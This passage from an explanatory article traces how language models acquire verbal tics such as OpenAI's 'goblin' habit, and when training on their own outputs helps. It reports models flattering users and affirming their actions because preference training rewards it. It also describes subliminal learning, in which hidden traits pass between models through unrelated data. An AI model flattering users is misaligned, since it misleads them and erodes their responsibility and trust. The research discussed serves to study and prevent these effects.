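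Since copying alone doesn't make a tic more common on average, SFT raises the rate only if the tic is more common in the data than in the model's current answers. This could happen if developers keep the answers that score best, because a reward that favours goblins leaves more of them in the data. It could also happen if Nerdy answers enter the data without the Nerdy prompt, so that the model learns them as ordinary answers.

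The traffic figures allow a rough estimate of this second effect. Suppose the SFT data had the same mix of personalities as ChatGPT's traffic but no personality prompts, and the new model mentioned goblins at the data's overall rate. Its ordinary answers would then mention goblins about 2.9 times as often as before, without any further reward. OpenAI hasn't said how it chose the data or which prompts accompanied the answers, so the real effect may have been smaller or larger. The increase would also happen only once, because the ordinary answers would then match the data's rate. Any further increase would have to come from a reward or from selection.

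Directly estimating what the reused goblin answers added would require training two copies of GPT-5.5 with the same reward and comparing them. One would train on the original SFT data, and the other on data in which equally playful answers without creatures replaced the goblin answers.

### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

Creature mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Users could no longer choose the prompt that had produced two-thirds of the goblin mentions, but the model still had the tendency that produced the rest.

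GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when Nerdy responses are left out. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and the SFT data already contained references to the creatures. OpenAI doesn't say exactly when it removed the old reward, so the model may also have been trained with it. Either the data or the reward could explain the increase.

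For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. For GPT-5.5, it added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, after employees noticed the habit in testing. The instruction, which Willison (2026) published on 28 April, forbids any mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

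The instruction suppresses the habit without changing the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that runs Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature references back. In principle, a developer could make the effect last by training the model on answers written under the instruction, as character training does with a persona. OpenAI hasn't reported doing this for the goblin habit.

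There seems to be no published goblin rate for any model after GPT-5.5, so it is hard to tell whether the fixes worked. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions". It suggests telling the model to avoid words such as "delve", "leverage" and "genuinely", conclusions labelled "Bottom Line:", and contrasts with an alternative that nobody raised. The list doesn't mention creatures, which may mean that they no longer stand out. But the guide gives advice, not measurements, and it may have left out less frequent habits.

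### Whether deleting the words is enough

A filter can catch only the words its designers know about. OpenAI started with goblins and gremlins, then found that its models also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter that removed every animal would also discard good answers. One phrase users reported, "Tragic little digital swamp creature", contains none of those six names. If the reward favoured this manner of speaking, a model could learn it from answers that contain none of these words.

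A trait can also pass between models with a common origin through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then trained a student model on those numbers, without giving it the instruction. The student sometimes named the teacher's favourite animal as its own, although this training data never mentioned the animal.

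In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several open models to find out when it works. They filtered out any text other than three-digit numbers and separators, and trained each student on 10,000 examples. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

They trained most of the students with LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a smaller trainable part:

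W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Training adjusts only the matrices A and B. The rank r limits how complex the change can be, and α sets its scale. The next table shows the percentage of the students' answers that contained "wolf" after training, when the teacher had a strong preference for wolves. Before training, it was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
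|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen's default | None | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | Qwen's default | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Transfer was strongest at middle LoRA ranks and needed similar prompts in training and testing. The best rank was 8 for a love of cats and 64 for a love of eagles, while a love of dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and they found no transfer in Llama 3.1. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way for traits to pass between models.

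This conclusion may not extend to commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent transfer when they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, which doesn't disclose its training method. Nief and colleagues could therefore study only open models. They also counted only exact words, which can miss a related preference. For example, models that had learned a preference for wolves often named the wolverine.

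The need for matching prompts may not give much protection either. Nief and colleagues switched the added weights on and off at different points in the prompt. Turning them on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the effect, and turning them off only there removed most of it. When the students trained with an empty system prompt, the effect depended on the formatting tokens that separate conversation turns.

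Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models that had learned to mention goblins. They replaced a trained model's activations at certain tokens with those of the untrained model. In models with a narrow goblin habit, doing this at the system prompt greatly reduced mentions of goblins. In the model that had learned the habit as a helpful assistant, the tokens that open the assistant's reply mattered more. Both studies suggest that a habit can attach to whatever part of the prompt stayed the same throughout training. If that part is the standard formatting, practically every conversation will contain it.

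In the goblin case, the playful style left visible after filtering is probably a bigger problem than any hidden signal. An answer can still be playful after someone removes the mention of a goblin, and a new model can learn that style directly, even if it has nothing in common with the model that wrote the data. The number sequences in these experiments had no style to learn.

A developer could test a filter by having two models answer the same prompts, one with the goblin habit and one that was never trained with the Nerdy reward. After filtering both sets of answers, the developer would train a new model on each. If the model trained on the first set used more creature metaphors of any kind than the other, the filter would have missed something.

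### Habits that may come from people's preferences

A verbal tic can also develop without any reuse of model outputs. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and public discussion up to October 2026. Several of the studies it describes suggest that tics can result from what people reward.

Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 overused words by tracking trends in scientific abstracts and comparing abstracts written by people with those written by GPT-3.5. Their comparisons between models suggested that preference training contributed to the overuse, but an exploratory study with people didn't establish how this happens.

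The evidence for flattery is stronger. Sharma and colleagues found that answers matching a user's stated view often receive higher preference ratings, and that training for those ratings can make a model less truthful. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average. In experiments with 2,405 participants, validating advice made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the validating assistants more. Training on preferences like these could easily lead a model to use stock praise even if it never trains on its own answers. Flattery differs from a verbal tic, though, because a model can flatter users in different words each time, or repeat a phrase while correcting them.

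OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it had made the model overly validating. Neither standard evaluations nor preference signals had revealed the problem, and preference scores are unlikely to reveal a habit that people like.

A fixed model can also make the style of a whole collection more uniform in a single pass, without repeated training. Sourati and colleagues studied more than 880,000 texts and found that having a model rewrite them reduced the variance in their complexity by 21% to 50%. Models aren't the only cause of uniformity, however. Papers on arXiv, a repository of scientific preprints, had started to become more alike in complexity before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

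These studies mostly concern older models, and Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest ones. The causes can also act together. For example, human raters may start a habit by slightly preferring a phrase, and self-training may then pass it to models whose raters never saw it.

### Telling the causes apart

A developer can start tracing a verbal tic by giving the model the same prompts after each stage of training. If the phrase is already common after pretraining, the model probably learned it from the pretraining text, which may include earlier models' writing. If it becomes common during supervised fine-tuning, the developer can check who or what wrote the examples. If its use rises only during reinforcement learning, the reward is a likely cause.

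Researchers could test whether people's taste is responsible by showing raters two versions of an answer that differ only in the phrase, and scoring both with the reward model. If the raters prefer the version with the phrase, the habit reflects their taste. If they have no preference but the reward model scores that version higher, the reward model is at fault. Repeating the training runs would help rule out sampling drift, which seldom spreads the same phrase twice.

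None of these tests can rely on word counts alone, because the word "goblin" belongs in an answer about fantasy fiction, and a long answer has more room for it than a short one. Wu and colleagues propose measuring both the share of answers that contain a phrase and the share in which a reader judges it unnecessary. Researchers also need to record the exact model and date. In September 2026, Xiaomi replaced a model because of repeated actions but kept its name, so results from before and after the change could be mistaken for results from the same model.

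To separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused answers, researchers would need to compare four versions of a model: one with neither, one with only the reward, one with only the reused answers, and one with both. Suppose goblins appear in 0.1% of answers from the first, 0.4% from the second and 0.2% from the third. If the two effects multiply, goblins should appear in about 0.8% of answers from the fourth. A rate of 2% would mean the two causes strengthen each other. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

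## When training on its own outputs improves a model

Training a model on its own outputs can make it more accurate if the process favours correct answers. In STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, a model writes worked solutions to problems with known answers, trains on the solutions that reach the right answer, then repeats the process. When it fails a problem, it is given the answer and writes a solution that leads to it. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to self-revision. A model rewrites its own solution without access to the verified one, and trains only on rewrites that are shorter, complete and correct.

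Training a model on its own outputs adds no new human text, so any improvement has to come from information the developer supplies, such as known answers, or from ability the model has but doesn't use reliably.

### Where a gain can come from

A model that usually fails a problem may still solve it occasionally. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. A single attempt was correct 31% of the time, but at least one of 32 attempts was correct for 78% of the puzzles. Training on the correct attempts could teach the model to solve more of these puzzles on the first try.

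A model can also improve by giving more probability to the answers it already favours. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40% and three wrong answers have 20% each. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them, as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does, raises the right answer to 57%. Training on these samples makes the change last. But if a single wrong answer has the other 60%, the same step lowers the right answer from 40% to 31%.

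Extra information can help too. In character training, for example, the model that writes the answers is given a constitution, but the model trained on them is not. A hint or a worked solution can be used the same way.

### What an imperfect filter does

Without an answer key, selection depends on the generation-verification gap, which is how much better a model is at recognising right answers than at producing them. One way to measure it is to compare the accuracy of the answers a model judges correct with the accuracy of all its answers. The gap can be wide for a sudoku, which is easier to check than to solve, and close to zero for a date the model has learned wrong.

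Suppose a share a of the answers are right, and a filter keeps right answers with probability r and wrong ones with probability w. The share of right answers in the next training set is then

a · r / (a · r + (1 − a) · w)

so the filter multiplies the odds of a right answer by r/w. When Qi and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B judge 50 right and 50 wrong answers, it approved 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. About 62% of its answers to the easiest puzzles, the kind used for training, are right. Out of 100 such answers, the filter would keep about 32 right and 16 wrong, which raises the share of right answers only from 62% to 67%.

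After one round of training on its own verdicts, the model approved 31 of the 50 right answers and nine of the wrong ones. Its accuracy on easy puzzles had also risen to 71%, so by the same calculation, 89% of the answers in its next training set would be right. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 started out approving 16 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so keeping only the answers it approved would hardly increase the share that were right.

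The researchers trained with DPO, so they also had to use the model's verdicts to choose the rejected answers. Suppose the model approves right answers at rate r and wrong answers at rate w. If it judges one right and one wrong answer to the same puzzle independently, it labels the pair correctly with probability r(1 − w) and the wrong way round with probability w(1 − r). At the 4-billion-parameter model's initial rates, 60% of the labelled pairs would be correct, compared with 52% for the smaller model, which is barely better than chance. These samples are small, and the difference between 26 and 21 approvals could be random.

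Better judgement should therefore help the next round of training. Hu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Large Language Models with Self-Generated Data Through Iterative Training*, train a model to critique its data as well as write it. They report that Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models improved at following instructions and at telling good answers from bad.

### Self-made labels against known solutions

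In the main experiment by Qi and colleagues, published in June 2026, a model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. An answer counted as right if enough verdicts approved it and as wrong if enough rejected it, and the researchers discarded the rest. They trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight. In a variant with revision, the model criticised and rewrote its answers, and the researchers kept an original answer and its revision only when the verdict changed from wrong to right. For comparison, the researchers also labelled answers using the known solutions.

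| Training | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| Model's own verdicts | 8.4% | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| Own verdicts, with revision | 7.8% | 42.2% | 52.8% |
| Known solutions | 12.5% | 46.6% | 53.6% |

The second row shows the best of four approval thresholds. The smallest model got worse with the other three, so choosing the threshold by test accuracy adds some outside information.

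Revision nearly matched the known solutions in the largest model. Qi and colleagues also counted what one revision did to the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 training puzzles:

| First answer | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 | 12 |
| Wrong | 27 | 14 |

Accuracy rose from 59% to 74%, close to the 76% at which it would level off if the rates at which the model corrected and spoiled answers stayed constant. The training method then filters out some of the spoiled answers, because one can enter the data as the preferred version only if the model marks the right version wrong and the wrong version right. In the smallest model, revision spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected, which probably explains why that model gained nothing.

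Each additional round helped less. Using its own verdicts, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 40.7% to 43.3% and then 44.1%. Moving to puzzles with four or five people in the second round raised it to 44.8%, while two such rounds with known solutions raised it to 53.3%. The paper reports that training on the model's own verdicts stays 8 to 13 points behind training with known solutions, but the upper figure compares one round of the first with two of the second. With equal numbers of rounds, the gap is about 6 points after one round and 8.5 after two.

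The model also reached 53.3% when the first round used its own verdicts and the second used known solutions, so leaving the answers out of the first round did not lower the score. In the opposite order, it reached at most 48.0%. The second round used the harder puzzles, where the model's own verdicts were probably least reliable.

Qi and colleagues conclude that self-training mostly makes a model more consistent at problems it could already solve. Over three rounds, accuracy at the first attempt rose by 13 points, but the share of puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed at about 78%. The second measure suits these puzzles poorly, because a puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers, and 32 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. The share also stayed flat on MATH500, a set of maths problems, but it started at 94% and had little room to rise.

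Gains outside the puzzles were small. After training on general maths and science problems, some of them without checkable answers, the same model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500 and fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on school maths. The researchers suspect the gains were small because the model couldn't reliably judge open-ended solutions. But its judgments were right more than 80% of the time on a sample of ordinary maths problems, compared with at most 60% on the puzzles. An equally good explanation may be that the model had less left to learn.

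### How good the check has to be

Any filter that keeps a larger share of right answers than wrong ones raises accuracy in the first round. For the gains to continue, it also has to catch the errors that survive that round. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers in 100 and filters them itself. It keeps all the right answers, always rejects 20 of the 40 errors, and always keeps the other 20. Filtering raises accuracy to 75%. If the next model reproduces that mix, filtering again changes nothing, because the filter keeps all the remaining errors. A filter that looks useful on average can therefore stop working after one round, and a model that is biased towards its own writing may keep even more of its mistakes.

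A second round can still help when the check is external. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trains a model to recover from failed solutions, then generates more data from problems where recovery also failed. Adding this second batch gave mixed results with 8,000 training examples. With 10,000, it raised scores by 7.1 and 10.0 points on two years of AIME, an American maths competition. Each year has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to two or three problems.

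Bakshi and Chakraborty instead consider a detector that removes machine-written text before training. The filter formula is the same, with human text in place of right answers. If a tenth of the data is human, and the detector keeps 90% of the human text and 30% of the machine-written text, the human share rises to 25%. With 1,000 tokens per round, their recurrence then gives a long-run error 2.3 times the initial error, compared with 5.2 times without the detector.

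This works only if the developer collects enough extra text to replace what the detector removes. Otherwise 360 tokens remain, and the error settles at 6.3 times its initial value, so the filter does more harm than good. Detectors also become less accurate as models improve. A detector's two error rates, the share of human text it discards and the share of model text it keeps, must add up to at least one minus the total variation distance between human and model text. That distance is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that a model text does. It shrinks as a model learns to write like a person. A test of correctness avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

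### Training on code that nobody checked

Filtering for correctness isn't always necessary. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models with 4 to 30 billion parameters write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, using a changed sampling temperature and cutting off unlikely tokens. (Self-distillation means that a model learns from its own outputs or from another copy of itself.) They discarded empty answers and one-line stubs but didn't run any of the code, then trained each model on its own solutions with ordinary SFT.

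All six models improved on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained the most, going from 42.4% to 55.3% of problems solved on the first attempt. Adjusting the original model's temperature at test time raised its score to at most 43.5%.

Zhang and colleagues begin their explanation by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as the value after "if n ==", but many wrong tokens still have a little probability. At a "fork", several tokens could lead to good solutions, for example because a function could begin with a loop or a recursive call. Lowering the sampling temperature reduces mistakes at locks but also reduces the variety of the model's choices at forks, and raising it does the reverse.

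Training on samples without the unlikely tokens removes most of the risk at locks while keeping several good options at forks. Small risks matter because programs contain so many locks. If each of 100 locks has a 1% chance of a wrong token, only 37% of programs get every lock right. Reducing the chance to 0.2% raises this to 82%. Because the trained model is less likely to make mistakes at locks, it can use a higher temperature to explore different solutions.

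The model's improvement is hard to explain as simply learning from its own correct programs. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues sampled training data at a temperature of 2 without excluding unlikely tokens. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and some broke down into gibberish in several languages. The model trained on them still solved 48.1% of the problems, 5.7 points more than before. That score came from the best combination of checkpoint and test temperature, but nearby combinations came within a point or two. The gain also depended on excluding unlikely tokens at test time, since the training data had included them.

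The evidence that solutions stayed varied is less convincing. The share of problems Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved at least once in five attempts rose by 18 points, compared with 13 points for single attempts. The researchers take this larger rise as a sign of diversity. But on a hard problem, raising the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 15% raises the chance of at least one success in five from 23% to 56%, even if the model writes the same solution every time it succeeds.

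The method also ran for only one round. Repeatedly cutting off unlikely tokens is one way models lose rare content, so a gain after the first round doesn't mean a tenth round would be safe.

### Learning from a better-informed copy

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, October 2026) goes further and uses no human-written problems. The method starts from topic names such as "Abstract Algebra". The model writes a question, a worked solution and an answer, then solves the question again in a fresh context and once more after paraphrasing it. The procedure keeps the question if the model reaches the same answer each time. The model then attempts each remaining question several more times, and the procedure drops those where every attempt matches the answer, because the model has little left to learn from them.

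Training uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student receives only the question and writes a response. The teacher also receives the worked solution and answer, and at every point in the student's response it computes probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The measure of their difference has an upper limit, so a few tokens on which the probabilities differ sharply can't dominate training.

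The teacher is a slowly changing average of the student. After each training step, its weights become

teacher_new = 0.95 · teacher_old + 0.05 · student

so it reflects roughly the last 20 steps, and one bad batch can't immediately become the target for the next. The weights of both copies carry over from round to round, which makes this continued training. Each round uses only about 285 questions. For Gemma 4 E2B, answering without a reasoning step, accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, changed as follows:

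| Rounds | 0 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 37.5% | 43.1% | 47.7% | 46.2% | 46.2% |

The model gained about ten points in seven rounds and kept most of that gain through the twentieth, with no sign of collapse. Without the averaging, it reached only 38.1%. Accuracy was 42.7% with no checks on the questions, 45.4% with the two re-solving checks, and 47.7% when the procedure also dropped questions that were too easy.

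Using the worked solution only as a hint seems to make the method less sensitive to wrong answers. Sick and colleagues turned off the checks and replaced three-quarters of the answers with wrong ones. These changes lowered the score of a model trained through SFT to imitate the generated solutions by 5.7 points, leaving it below its starting level. The student in their method lost only 1.9 points and stayed 3.3 above its starting level, probably because the teacher can give little weight to an implausible hint. The hint still has to be relevant for most of the benefit, since giving the teacher a solution to a different question on the same topic improved the score by only 2.7 points.

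The headline ten-point gain, though, comes from an artificially weak setting in which the model answered without reasoning first. When the original model could reason, it scored 69.9%, and training raised this only to 71.1%. Much of the ten-point gain may therefore come from the model giving directly answers it could already work out. Accuracy on school maths with reasoning rose more, from 72.7% to 80.9%. But training on three domains at once lowered accuracy on MATH-500, which wasn't one of them, from 56.5% to 51.6%.

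Sick and colleagues acknowledge that their checks measure consistency, not truth. A model that always recommends testing yeast at 80 °C would pass every one. They also have no way to decide when to stop without labelled data, and they needed MMLU's answer key to show that the seventh round was better than the twelfth.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) applies the same principle in two stages. It first trains a model to revise its answers, then trains it to give directly the kind of answer it used to reach by revising. Scores rose by 10.5% for one model and 10.4% for another. Most of the gain came from the first stage, but the second cut response length by at least half.

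### What carries over to character

Learning from a better-informed copy of the model is the easiest method to apply to character, because the copy can be given a constitution instead of a worked solution. The pipelines in Open Character Training and *Teaching Claude Why* already work this way, but they have no answer key to show whether the seventh round produced a better character than the twelfth.

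Concentrating probability on a model's likeliest outputs is riskier in conversation than in code, because an unlikely token in a program is often a mistake, while an unlikely way of comforting someone may be the best one. Training of this kind strengthens whatever character the model already shows most often. In the first section's bread example, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 100% would raise the blunt answer from 60% to 78%.

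A correctness filter stops changing the model once every answer is right, because it no longer rejects any. But one of two answers can always be warmer, so a filter that selects the warmer one keeps changing the model even after it is warm enough. A developer who wants a certain degree of warmth would have to reject answers that are too warm as well as those that aren't warm enough.

*Beyond Output Critique* (2026) points out that *Self-Refine* made large gains on tasks scored by preference, such as dialogue, where GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6. Its gains on reasoning were modest, which the paper attributes to models' limited ability to find errors. A preference score can also rise because the answers contain more stock sympathy that the judge likes, so these results don't necessarily show that self-revision is better suited to character than to reasoning.

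Training for correctness can also change a model's style. The model in *Reflective Recovery* used noticeably more phrases that signal reflection than a model trained on ordinary filtered solutions. These phrases may help it reason, but checking only the final answer would keep them even if they didn't. So a developer who self-trains a model only on maths may still need to check its style.

### What could stand in for a correctness test

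A developer can test some parts of a model's character without relying on anyone's taste. To test candour, the developer can ask questions with known answers and check whether the model admits to guessing more often when it is wrong. To test for flattery, the developer can submit the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. However, these tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include, and a model can learn to pass them without acquiring the trait, so a model that hedges well on trivia might still praise a hopeless business plan.

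People can judge things that no such test captures, like whether a reply to someone grieving is kind or merely polite. But they tend to reward flattery, and a reviewer who reads one answer at a time has no reason to object to a phrase that appears in thousands of others. Reviewers also can't read everything. If a model invents a new principle in one of every 10,000 self-reflections, a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including an example.

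A different model could judge all 10,000 without the first model's preference for its own writing, but it may share many of the first model's other preferences, since developers train models on similar text and preference data. It may also take sarcasm literally, as the judges in *Side Effects of Character Training* may have done.

Breaking a judgement into narrower questions might help. It is easier to judge whether an answer says that the yeast's age is a guess than whether the answer is candid. In *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, a model writes specific criteria for each question, and a small, fixed judge scores answers against them. The criteria earn a reward if they lead the judge to rank a pair of answers correctly. This lets a judge with as few as 0.6 billion parameters provide a useful training signal. But the pairs come from the model's own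 outputs, with no human labels, so the criteria could come to reliably reproduce a mistaken idea of which answer is better. A fixed judge can't drift along with the model, but any bias it has affects every round in the same direction.

Counts of overused phrases can catch repetition that reviewers miss because they see one answer at a time. The counts take little compute, need no judge, and make it easy to spot a rise from one round to the next. But like OpenAI's goblin filter, they miss unlisted habits and ignore context.

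A developer can measure any judge's error rates for character in the same way as for puzzles. People would label a few hundred answers as fitting the constitution or not, and the developer would count how many of each kind the judge keeps. If it keeps 90% of the fitting answers and 60% of the others, the filter multiplies the odds of a fitting answer by only 1.5. The developer would need to repeat the count in each round, because the model's remaining faults will increasingly be those the judge lets through. The count is also only as accurate as the labels, and people who disagree about what counts as warm can't determine how often the judge is wrong.
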